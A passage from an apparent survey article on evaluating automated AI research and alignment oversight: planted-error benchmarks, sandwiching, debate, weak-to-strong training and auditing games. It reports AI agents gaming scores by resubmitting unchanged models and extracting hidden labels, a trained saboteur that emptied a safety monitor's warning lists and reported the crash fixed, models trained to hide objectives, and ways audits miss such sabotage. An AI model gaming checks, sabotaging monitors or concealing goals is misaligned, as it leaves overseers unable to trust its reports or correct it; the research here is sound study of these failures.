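| General | 82.2 | 72.7 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| All | 70.6 | 61.3 | 76.7 | 81.1 |

Skepthical's overall lead in astrophysics is statistically significant, but GPT-5.5's lead in machine learning is not. Zubeldia and colleagues suggest that the models can recall enough of the machine-learning literature to detect many false citations without looking them up.

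The results depend heavily on how the tester sets up the reviewer. Given only a one-sentence request for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 60.5 percent of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9 percent. Claude Code, an agent running on Opus 4.7, found 28.8 percent with the same request and 61.0 percent with detailed instructions. Even then it never fetched a cited paper, although it was able to. A low detection rate may therefore mean only that the reviewer checked less than it could have.

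To measure false alarms, Zubeldia and colleagues used a panel of models, along with software for equations and numbers, to judge the complaints about the unaltered papers. For most reviewers, fewer than 10 percent of the complaints were clearly false. Complaints about mathematics were much less reliable. Across the leading systems, 30 percent of them were false in astrophysics and 67 percent in machine learning. The unaltered papers probably contained errors of their own. Skepthical raised 106 complaints about the 15 astrophysics papers, and the panel judged only about three clearly false. The others were either confirmed problems or ambiguous.

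Missing information may be harder to notice than a wrong statement. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by deleting text that a reader needs. GPT-5.5 found 71, the most of any single system, and the weakest system found 30. Together the systems found 93, and the seven that they all missed were omissions. For example, Litvak had removed one paper's statement that its authors had reported all their measures.

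Running the same model three times found no additional errors, but adding different models found many. This is expected if copies of one model make correlated mistakes. Litvak did not measure false alarms, though GPT-5.5 made 512 comments to find its 71 errors.

In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) test whether a model can spot a bad experiment before anyone runs it, which an automated alignment researcher would have to do constantly. They took 1,858 experiment designs from published machine-learning papers and made a second version of each with one flaw in its method. For instance, the flawed version might change another factor along with the one under study, so nobody could tell which caused the result. The model sees each pair twice, once in each order, and gets credit only if it picks the sounder design both times. Random guessing would score 25 percent.

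Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9 percent. The older Opus 4.6 chose correctly in about 66 percent of single presentations, but it chose correctly in both orders for only 43 percent of the pairs. Models often chose the flawed design because it was more specific, more open about its procedure or closer to common practice.

These scores don't estimate how often a model would miss a flaw in ordinary work. Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that a panel of models found easy, which lowers the scores. Human validators judged about 86 percent of a sample to be valid, so some of the supposed mistakes may be errors in the test. The task also reveals that one design is worse than the other, so it cannot measure how often the models would object to a sound experiment.

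### Estimating the errors that remain

What a developer mostly wants to know about is the errors that nobody planted. Suppose testers plant 100 errors in a large body of AI-written research and a reviewer finds 70 of them. It also reports 35 other errors, all of which experts confirm. If the reviewer is as good at finding real errors as planted ones, those 35 are 70 percent of the real errors. There were then 35/0.7 = 50 real errors, and 15 remain. For *P* planted errors, of which the reviewer finds *p*, and *r* real errors found, the estimate is:

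errors remaining = r × (P − p)/p

Chance makes this estimate rough. A reviewer that finds 70 of 100 planted errors could, at 95 percent confidence, have a true detection rate anywhere from about 60 to 78 percent, which would mean it missed between 10 and 23 real errors. Undetected false alarms would also inflate the estimate. If seven of the 35 reported errors were not errors at all, the estimate should have been 12.

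The estimate is much further off if real errors are harder to find than planted ones. If the reviewer finds only 35 percent of real errors, there were 100 of them, and 65 remain instead of 15. If the reviewer finds only 10 percent, 315 remain. The testers could not tell these cases apart, because in each one the reviewer finds 70 planted errors and 35 real ones.

Real errors may be harder to find than planted ones because they have already got past whoever did and checked the work. If the researcher and the reviewer are copies of one model, the reviewer may also share the misconception that caused the error and so miss it.

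Litvak suggests a partial correction, making a separate estimate for each type of error. Suppose that 80 of the planted errors were wrong statements, of which the reviewer found 68 (85 percent), and 20 were omissions, of which it found two (10 percent). If the 35 real errors it found were 30 wrong statements and five omissions, the estimated total is 30/0.85 + 5/0.1, or about 85. About 50 errors would remain undetected, over three times the first estimate. As Litvak points out, the method doesn't work for types of error that no system can find. It also assumes that within each type, real errors are no harder to find than planted ones.

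Researchers can also test reviewers on natural errors that came to light in some other way. Ebadian and colleagues mention SPOT, a 2025 benchmark built from published papers that were later corrected or retracted. However, like ChatGPT's natural bugs, these are errors that somebody eventually found.

### How a withheld-answer test works

In a withheld-answer test, testers choose a question that they or their collaborators have already answered. The answer must not appear in the model's training data or on any website the model can reach, so a finished but unpublished study is a good source. A study published after the training data ends also works well if the testers restrict the model's web access. The testers give the AI researcher the question and a budget of time and computing power, but no hint about which approach worked. They then compare its result with theirs, or ask the people who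 did the original study to judge it.

Clymer's proposal to remove several years of research from the training data is a demanding way to withhold answers. Testers can also withhold only the benchmark they will use for the final score. This suits problems where nobody knows the best solution but improvements are measurable.

### Ten alignment failures and a hidden benchmark

Anthropic's August 2026 study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), used a hidden benchmark in this way. Its agents, mentioned earlier, tried to train faults such as deception and sycophancy out of models. Five agents worked on each of ten faults for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, described it in writing before seeing any result, and used it to train a small open model for about half an hour. It then received the trained model's scores on three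 to five benchmarks and tried again. The agents never saw the test questions, and their instructions did not mention that the testers would check the results on another benchmark.

The score was the percentage by which training closed the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. Chen and colleagues report that the best methods closed 26 percent of the gap for sycophancy, 82 percent for deception and 96 percent for reward hacking. For each of the ten faults, the top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Gains persisted on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents had only one benchmark to optimise, their improvements did not carry over to other tests, which supports using varied tests rather than more of the same kind.

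Chen and colleagues also used the hidden benchmark to choose which leading methods to test further, so Petri provides cleaner evidence about those methods. Petri is an automated audit in which one model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour in another. In these audits, the chosen methods did better than the untrained model on almost every fault and conversation length.

The check on general ability used 200 test prompts, so it could detect only a drop of more than about 11 to 13 points. The trained models passed it even though they became worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Chen and colleagues say the check can rule out a collapse in ability but cannot establish that ability is unchanged.

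The human baseline came from 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. For three of the seven, no human idea both improved the score and passed the ability check.

The agents could revise their methods and made about 150 attempts per fault, so luck probably inflated the best result. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. They take it as support for having people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods and people refine those methods. Giving agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference to their scores.

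A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. None of the 39 was among the methods Chen and colleagues report as best. The true rate could be higher, because a monitor catches only the cheating it can recognise. These agents were not trying hard to evade it.

In a smaller experiment, Chen and colleagues asked a model to help align a more capable one, which is the situation that matters for successor models. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours working on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training. It brought the early version's alignment score in the Petri audit to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. Because Sonnet 5 was optimising its results on this audit, which covers only the ten faults, the score is weaker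 evidence about the model's wider behaviour than a good result on a hidden test would be.

### Unpublished studies judged by their authors

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central question from each of two unpublished papers but withheld the papers themselves. Both had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional computing power for experiments, and web access. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if for the conference, and the scores were 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

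The agents ran hundreds of experiments and did all the engineering without human help, except with one bug in the agent software. Their first hypotheses resembled those of the original authors, but the agents abandoned these hypotheses after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data and then wrote up weak negative results. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with over half of their model budget unspent.

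Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, so the failures look more like poor judgement than dishonesty. They disagree about whether the underlying problem is a lack of creativity, poor judgement or a tendency to get stuck on an early idea.

The agents also had AI reviewers for their drafts. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, but did not rethink the research. Because both papers deserved rejection, Kirgis and colleagues cannot tell whether this reviewer recognises bad work or rejects everything. Having it review a good paper as well would have helped them find out, as an unaltered copy does in a planted-error test.

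The researchers repeated one of the two tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and saw most of the same problems. This makes it less likely that the first model or its software caused them, but the study still covers only two research questions. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred the approach they had spent months on themselves. The original authors also had more time and used far more computing power than the AI. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and they disclose this as a possible source of bias.

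### Leaked answers and gradable tasks

Testers can't reuse a withheld answer indefinitely. Litvak says publishing his benchmark ends its usefulness, though other testers could repeat the exercise with ten new papers. Zubeldia and colleagues used papers that appeared after the models' training data ended. Ebadian and colleagues used papers from 2024 to 2026, and the models may have seen some of them. In one case a model claimed to remember the original paper, quoted it incorrectly and chose the flawed design.

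Most of the benchmarks that Chen and colleagues hid from their agents come from published work, so Claude may already have learned about them in training. The unpublished studies offered better protection, but one has since become public, and a future model could be trained on it.

Testers also choose tasks that they can grade. Zubeldia and colleagues left out novelty, importance and missing controls because these generally lack a clear right answer. Chen and colleagues limited themselves to faults with existing benchmarks, and excluded a benchmark if the untrained model scored above 90 percent or below 5 percent. Nobody has a comparable benchmark for a threat model or an argument that a new system is safe. *Tampered ML* comes somewhat closer to testing this kind of judgement, because testers can make one design worse than another without knowing how good either is.

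Claude Opus 4.8 did well in Anthropic's study, where it had to improve a score that someone else had defined, and badly in the one by Kirgis and colleagues, where it had to decide which experiments would settle an open question. The agents also had different software, goals and graders, so the comparison doesn't show how much the type of task mattered. It does show that a model can succeed at crisp research tasks while failing at fuzzy ones. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

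Fuzzy tasks are also much harder to run in large numbers. Software and AI judges can grade thousands of planted errors, but each unpublished study takes days of work by the few people who know the answer. Even if both of the agents' papers had been good enough, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure rate would have been about 78 percent.

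## Sandwiching: checking non-experts and AI against experts

A tester can also use withheld answers to test the people who supervise an AI researcher. Supervisors need a way to tell when the AI is wrong, even when it knows more than they do. Sandwiching tests whether they can do this by using non-experts as the supervisors, on questions that experts can already answer and grade.

### How the design works

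Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed sandwiching in 2021. The name refers to the AI's ability, which lies between the non-experts' and the experts'. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned the idea into an experimental procedure and ran the first test of it. They illustrate it with Cotra's example of medical advice. A language model has absorbed more medical research than any one doctor, along with outdated studies and uninformed posts from social media. A group of people without medical training must get only sound advice from the model, without consulting doctors or the medical literature.

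The non-experts keep adjusting how they supervise the model until they are convinced it is reliable. The experts then compare it with a model they have supervised themselves. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies this design to people who want software but can't judge code, and uses the gap between the two results to measure how well a supervision method works. If the gap is too large, the researchers change the method and repeat the exercise. They want a method that non-experts can eventually apply correctly at the first attempt, because nobody will be able to correct them once an AI system exceeds every expert.

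In a company that uses AI researchers, the staff would be the non-experts. Carlsmith's physicists, who try to recover results in string theory without specializing in it, would be in a similar position. A pass is evidence about a method of supervision when particular people use it with a particular model. It doesn't establish that the model would behave well under weaker supervision.

### The first test, and a less favourable one

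Bowman and colleagues gave five people multiple-choice exam questions, many on specialised subjects. Another five answered questions about short stories of about 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, which is too little time to read the story. All ten could question an AI assistant freely. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
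| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best prompting | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| People with the model, weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

On average, help from the model closed 55 percent of the gap between unaided people and experts on the exam questions and 63 percent on the reading task. Participants cross-examined the model, for instance by asking about each possible answer separately and restarting the conversation in between.

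The experiment was easier than a full sandwiching test. Answer keys took the place of experts, and participants saw the correct answer after each question, which real supervisors could not do. Bowman and colleagues also excluded one person from each group who had outscored the model when working alone. The remaining participants were often overconfident. When their combined vote on an exam question reached the maximum confidence of 99 percent, it was right 81 percent of the time.

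Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the exam data and found that participants were less likely to be right after a longer conversation with the model. This suggests a simpler explanation for some of the improvement. People may have answered for themselves when they knew the subject and accepted the model's answer when they did not. A person and a model working this way can do better together than either does alone, even if the person can't tell when the model is wrong, but the advantage disappears when the model knows everything the person knows.

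Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people four questions each, on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the researchers chose the questions so that an AI model was right on exactly three of the four. Participants were right 55 percent of the time before talking to the model and 71 percent afterwards. They would have scored 75 percent by accepting every answer it gave.

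The average obscures how participants did on questions the model had got wrong, which is the result that matters most for supervision. Each participant faced one question that the model had answered incorrectly when the researchers tested it beforehand, and only 72 of the 192 (38 percent) got it right, fewer than would be expected from tossing a coin. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model supported the right answer in the conversation despite its earlier error. In another 40, the participant drew contradictions out of the model or pieced the answer together from several replies, so some participants could get the right answer from an unreliable model, as a supervisor has to.

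Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they did better on questions the model got wrong. In a second study, people who checked a model's answers online became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

### Debate between two AI systems

Reading arguments for both sides is a minimal form of debate, a method Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems defend opposing answers, and a weaker judge picks one. The method depends on true arguments being easier to defend than false ones. Researchers usually compare it with "consultancy", in which one AI argues for an answer the experimenter assigns, which is correct half the time.

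*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews large debate experiments that two groups ran in 2024. Khan and colleagues let the debaters read a text that the judge could not see, so the debaters were certain to know more. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges find the right answer, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further. In consultancy, however, judges agreed more with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result, as Recchia and colleagues note. Kenton and colleagues used weak AI models as judges on many kinds of task, and found that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone when there was no hidden text.

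By 2026, researchers could put human judges at a disadvantage without hiding a text from them. Carro and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic airliners, with each copy making three short contributions. The judges were members of the public, and the researchers arranged the questions so that about half of them started with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while consultancy left it at about 50 percent. The accuracy of weighted votes by groups of judges rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

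This is some of the better evidence that debate can correct people who start out wrong. But a judge who is right 58 percent of the time on questions with two answers is still a poor safeguard. On a related point that the debate had not covered, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

AI judges did not benefit in the same way. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, possibly by chance. A company with thousands of research results to review would mostly need AI judges, and the results for people don't show how well those judges would perform.

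Researchers have also begun to train models with debate. According to Carro and colleagues, Wells and colleagues found in a 2026 study that training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but that the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues found in another 2026 study that debate training led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on AI feedback.

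### Weak-to-strong training

Experiments with human judges are slow. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a version of sandwiching that doesn't need them. A small, weak model takes the place of the human supervisor and labels a set of examples, with many mistakes. Researchers then train a larger, stronger model on those labels and test whether it becomes more accurate than the weak model. For comparison, they train another copy of the strong model on correct labels, which stand in for the experts.

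The usual measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (strong model taught by weak model − weak model) / (strong model taught with correct labels − weak model)

Suppose the weak model is right 60 percent of the time and the strong model reaches 90 percent when trained on correct labels. If the strong model reaches 81 percent when trained on the weak model's labels, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is (81 − 60)/(90 − 60), or 0.7. The PGR is 0 if the strong model does only as well as the weak model, 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels, and negative if it does worse than the weak model.

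PGR becomes unstable when the gap is small. If correct labels brought the strong model only to 64 percent, one extra correct answer in a hundred would add 0.25 to the score. Researchers also need correct labels to calculate PGR, so they can't measure it on a problem that nobody has solved.

### Agents that researched their own supervision

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, Anthropic, April 2026) describes an experiment in which nine AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 tried to improve weak-to-strong training. The agents had to teach a model with four billion parameters to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, using labels from a model with half a billion. They devised methods, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents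 reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

The score of 0.97 may overstate how well the agents did, because they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked and so adjusted their methods to the test. Their results on other tasks are better evidence. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on judging mathematical answers and 0.47 on judging code. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse on code.

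Agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

- On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct and ignored the weak teacher.
- On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked.
- Some trained with many random starting points and kept whichever scored best.
- Some extracted the hidden labels by changing a single prediction, submitting again and watching whether the score went up.

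Wen and colleagues had tried to make the tasks hard to game but predicted none of these tricks. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was very strict. Some of the shortcuts in mathematics and coding also worked on a second set of test questions, chosen to differ from the training questions, so testing on a set like this would not necessarily have exposed them. Wen and colleagues recommend testing the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets, as Anthropic later did with the hidden benchmark in its August study.

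The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The result improved by half a point, which could be due to chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the full report identifies it as one that scored 0.78. Wen and colleagues suspect that they did not draw out the larger model's knowledge well enough. One trial cannot settle whether the agents' methods work at scale, but it gives reason to doubt that a high PGR on small models predicts success on larger ones.

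The experiment also gives some evidence about whether copies of a model work independently. When the researchers suggested a different starting direction to each agent, the agents explored a range of ideas. Without these suggestions, they soon converged on a few ideas, and their best score was nearly three times the human score, compared with four times when they had the suggestions.

### When the experts disagree

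PGR suits automated research because a computer can calculate it. Much alignment research has no such score and can only be checked against the judgment of experienced researchers. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026), an Anthropic benchmark, tests whether models can judge which of two proposals for AI safety research is better.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were. Four researchers judged the proposals for each question, first alone. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher, with strong confidence, had scored at least two points apart after discussion.

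Other researchers agreed with these preferences 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time, and the other 18 scored between 41 and 59 percent. A model guessing on 92 pairs would usually score within about ten points of 50 percent, so even the best score is barely distinguishable from guessing. But Fable 5 improved from 48 to 60 percent when allowed to reason for longer, which makes luck a less likely explanation. The models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question. Hiding the question raised their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

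The researchers' first judgements were hardly more consistent than the models'. Before any discussion or filtering, two researchers who judged the same proposals agreed on which was better 53 percent of the time. To check whether discussion helped, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's judgements with those of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not been in the same discussion.

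| Judgements included | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Any confidence | 53% | 49% |
| Strong confidence only | 59% | 68% |

Discussion did not raise agreement overall. It raised agreement only among judgements that researchers held with strong confidence, which made up 65 of the 353 comparisons after discussion. Talking may have helped researchers learn which of their opinions were well founded, or keeping only the confident judgements may have selected the easy cases. Either way, the benchmark leaves out most of the disagreements, which are the decisions a developer would most want help with.

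A rough calculation connects agreement with accuracy. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, that every researcher identifies it with probability *q*, and that their mistakes are independent. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

Agreement of 53 percent then implies that each researcher is right about 62 percent of the time. Agreement of 68 percent implies 80 percent, and 77 percent implies about 87 percent. Even a perfect judge would therefore match the benchmark's answers only about 87 percent of the time. If researchers share a mistaken view, as human judges often do, the formula overstates their accuracy.

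In the recorded discussions, misread proposals caused 17 percent of the disagreement and unfamiliarity with earlier work caused 9 percent. More care could remove both. Another 23 percent came from different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work on other models. Experiments might settle those, but conversation can't. A further 21 percent came from different views of what makes research valuable, where there may be no mistake to correct.

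Expert opinion is therefore a much weaker standard than a planted error. In TASTE it also depends heavily on individuals, since one researcher supplied about 40 percent of the preferred answers. A model that scored 77 percent would predict what these researchers like about as well as a colleague would. The benchmark doesn't measure whether the projects they like turn out well.

### From known answers to unknown ones

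Sandwiching is useful to a developer only if supervision that works where experts know the answer also works where nobody does. The main reason to expect this is that the non-experts never see the answer. A supervisor can catch a model contradicting itself whether or not any expert knows the answer. Researchers can also widen the gap in knowledge by repeating a test with stronger models or less knowledgeable supervisors. If a method remained accurate in several fields as the gap widened, it would be reasonable to expect it to work on problems slightly beyond the experts.

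So far, the measurements mostly suggest the opposite. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study of four oversight games, including debate and a search for backdoors in code. Debate did best for a given difference in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger. Khan and colleagues' results on consultancy and Recchia and colleagues' reanalysis also suggest that simple forms of supervision become less useful as models improve.

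Questions with known answers may also be easier to supervise. *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, a research agenda from the British AI Security Institute, lists "obfuscated arguments" among the unsolved problems. In these, a dishonest AI makes an argument so complicated that an honest opponent cannot efficiently point out the mistake. An expert who knows the answer can reject the conclusion without finding the flaw. On an open question, the judge cannot do this, and may have to choose between a false argument and an honest opponent who can only say that something in it must be wrong.

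These tests also don't fully exclude expert help. A language model learned medicine and law largely from what experts wrote, so its most natural answer is often theirs. Drawing out that answer doesn't show that non-experts could draw out a discovery that no person has made. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, noting that multiple-choice questions like theirs are common on the web. A scheming model could also answer honestly whenever it expects someone to know the answer, and deceive only on open questions.

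Some critics of Cotra's proposal doubt that a general solution is close, because people have faced the same problem for centuries. A business owner who knows no law can hire a good lawyer and still get a worse contract than an owner who understands both the law and the business. The comparison is fair, although people can question a thousand copies of an AI or set two copies against each other, which the owner can't do with a lawyer.

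Failures are better evidence about unsolved problems than successes are. If supervisors mostly miss a model's errors when experts could have corrected them, there is little reason to trust the same method on harder work. A success justifies trusting the method only slightly beyond the tested range, and a developer can do so with more confidence after measuring how quickly accuracy falls as the gap grows. To make such measurements more relevant, AISI is looking for test problems that resemble future alignment research and on which larger models perform the same as smaller ones or worse. It says it is not aware of any earlier work on this.

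## Auditing games: blind searches for planted objectives

Sandwiching tests whether supervisors can recognise a wrong answer, but not whether anyone would notice that a model has a hidden objective. No group of experts can say whether a model has one. In an auditing game, the answer is known because a red team trains an objective into the model, which a blue team then has to find.

### What a game measures

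When auditors examine an ordinary model and find nothing, they can't tell whether the model is harmless or they missed something. In an auditing game, the red team knows whether it planted a flaw, so it can count the misses. If it also gives the auditors some models without a planted flaw, it can count the false alarms.

A developer needs to know an audit's detection rate and its false alarm rate to interpret the result. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of having a hidden objective, and the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit detects 90 percent of hidden objectives, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1.1 percent. If it detects only 35 percent, a clean result lowers the chance to about 6.7 percent. If the audit detects 90 percent but also flags 20 percent of benign models, a flagged model has a one in three chance of having a hidden objective.

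### A model trained to please reward models

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran with Claude 3.5 Haiku. AI companies train chatbots partly with a reward model, a second AI system that imitates human judgement and scores the chatbot's replies. The team aimed to create a chatbot whose objective was to get high scores from reward models, regardless of what the user wanted.

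The red team invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate, even one for an omelette. It trained Haiku on AI-written documents that presented these errors as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five. The 52 behaviours were connected only by the model's belief that reward models scored them highly, so the red team concluded that the model had learned the general objective. Such a model readily admits what it is doing by default, so the red team also trained it to conceal its reasons, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions.

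Four teams of auditors investigated the model, knowing only that something was wrong with it. After a period of open-ended work, the red team showed them one of the 52 behaviours and asked for its cause and a list of other behaviours with the same cause. The three teams with access to a sample of the training data answered correctly. They found the few documents that described the errors, and could then read the full list or ask the model for it. The fourth team, which had no access to the data, failed.

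In the best-performing team, a single researcher found the documents in 90 minutes. The researcher used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features people can try to interpret, and looked for features that became active when a prompt mentioned an AI model with concerning behaviours. Marks and colleagues later found that searching the training data for text similar in meaning to the prompt worked equally well, which weakened the evidence that the autoencoder had extracted knowledge the model was hiding. The internal features had a clearer advantage when the auditor started from an odd recipe. A text search then returned only more recipes, while the features active while the model wrote the recipe included some about reward-model errors. The researchers switched those features on and off and established that they helped cause the model to add chocolate.

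Anthropic warns that a real hidden objective may not trace back to a small, readable part of the training data, and that four teams are too few to show firmly which methods work best. The game also had no benign models, so it did not measure the rate of false alarms.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) used the same documents to rebuild the model on Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights anyone can download. Two techniques that had worked on the original failed on the copy. When auditors made the original model write the user's side of a conversation, 1.2 percent of samples revealed something about the errors, compared with 11.4 percent when they made it complete a third-person description of the assistant. For the copy, both rates were close to zero after it was trained to resist questioning. The researchers also found an internal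 feature that was active when the copy exploited the errors. They didn't run an auditing game, so they don't know whether auditors would have noticed it.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, later tried an introspection adapter on this copy. The adapter is a small addition to a model's weights, trained on many models with known behaviours, that makes a model describe what it has learned. In answer to 100 questions, the copy described 16 of the 52 behaviours with the adapter and two without it. It never mentioned the aim of scoring well with reward models, so auditors would have had a list of odd behaviours and still needed to work out the cause.

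### Anthropic's audit and three saboteurs

Sabotage is a direct worry for a company that uses AI researchers. Anthropic already has Claude models write research code, generate training data, monitor other agents and help assess new models. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's pre-release audit would detect a model that sabotages this work.

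They started from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with knowledge of Anthropic's internal systems and made three saboteurs. The set also included two benign models. To make the saboteurs, they instructed a model to sabotage Anthropic's work, removed the instructions and the model's private reasoning from the transcripts, and trained on what was left. One saboteur was also trained on invented documents in which Claude turns against Anthropic after seeing it behave unethically. The saboteurs were "overt", meaning they were not trained to evade an audit. When asked to fix a crashing safety monitor, one saboteur emptied the lists of warning signs that the monitor searched for and reported the crash as fixed.

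The audit began with Petri, the automated auditor that Chen and colleagues also used to check their trained models. For each audit, Petri used about 700 starting instructions to produce about 2,100 transcripts, along with scores and a summary report. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to classify the five models. He classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97 percent for the saboteurs and below 50 percent for the benign models.

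On its own, the automated auditor exposed only the saboteur trained to do as much damage as possible. Petri had usually flagged sabotage by the other two correctly in individual transcripts. But the summary reports didn't include this evidence, and the two models' average scores were no worse than the benign models'.

An average can hide such evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that ordinary transcripts score 2 out of 10 for misbehaviour, and that 20 of the 2,100 contain blatant sabotage and score 9. Those 20 raise the average by 20 × 7/2,100, or about 0.07 points. All five models, including the benign ones, often misbehaved erratically, which could easily obscure a difference that small. Bowman instead read the highest-scoring transcripts, and these 20 would rank near the top.

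Treutlein and colleagues note that all three saboteurs would have stood out if the benign models had behaved as well as the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the benign models also scored much worse than the released model, so an auditor who flagged every model with a worse score would have caught the saboteurs but wrongly accused both benign models.

Five models are too few to measure an audit's accuracy. Even if each result is independent, an audit that detects all three saboteurs could, at 95 percent confidence, have a detection rate as low as 37 percent. An audit that clears both benign models could have a false-alarm rate as high as 78 percent.

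The saboteurs were also easier to catch than a careful one would be. All of them did blatant damage some of the time, in some cases on coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to see it. If a model made only mistakes that looked honest, no single transcript would prove sabotage, and auditors would have to compare its average performance across many tasks. Treutlein and colleagues have not seen their automated agents make such comparisons well. They add that a model might behave well whenever it noticed an audit. The test is fairly good evidence that Anthropic would notice a clumsy saboteur, but an AI researcher that sabotaged alignment work would have strong reason to make its sabotage look like ordinary error.

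### AuditBench and the effect of training

Games with human auditors are slow, and no one can play the same game blind twice. Automated auditors can repeat an audit as often as researchers like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an early one that held hundreds of conversations in parallel and uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours. Anthropic used it to assess Claude 4.

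Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models to measure such auditors more systematically. The models cover 14 behaviours, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Each behaviour appears in four models, one for each combination of two ways of instilling it and two ways of teaching the model to hide it. The researchers instilled a behaviour by training a model either on conversations that demonstrate it or on documents that describe it. They report that, before any training in concealment, the models trained on documents confessed in answer to about 51 percent of test prompts and the models trained on conversations to about 9 percent. The weaker concealment method trains a model on replies that reveal nothing, and the stronger one also penalises replies that confess.

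The auditor is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questions a model, writes up to 25,000 tokens (short units of text) and then makes ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A second AI system, which has the right answer, counts the audit as a success if any guess matches. The researchers ran 16 audits of every model with each of 13 sets of tools. The table gives the percentage of successful audits for some of them.

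| Tool added to plain chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3 |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9 |
| Forcing the start of a reply, with a helper model | 51.6 |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2 |
| Having the model continue plain text, with a helper | 58.0 |

The helper is another model that writes up to 100 varied prompts at once. Without it, the last three tools did no better than plain chat. Agents that could use text continuation did not try it in two thirds of their audits.

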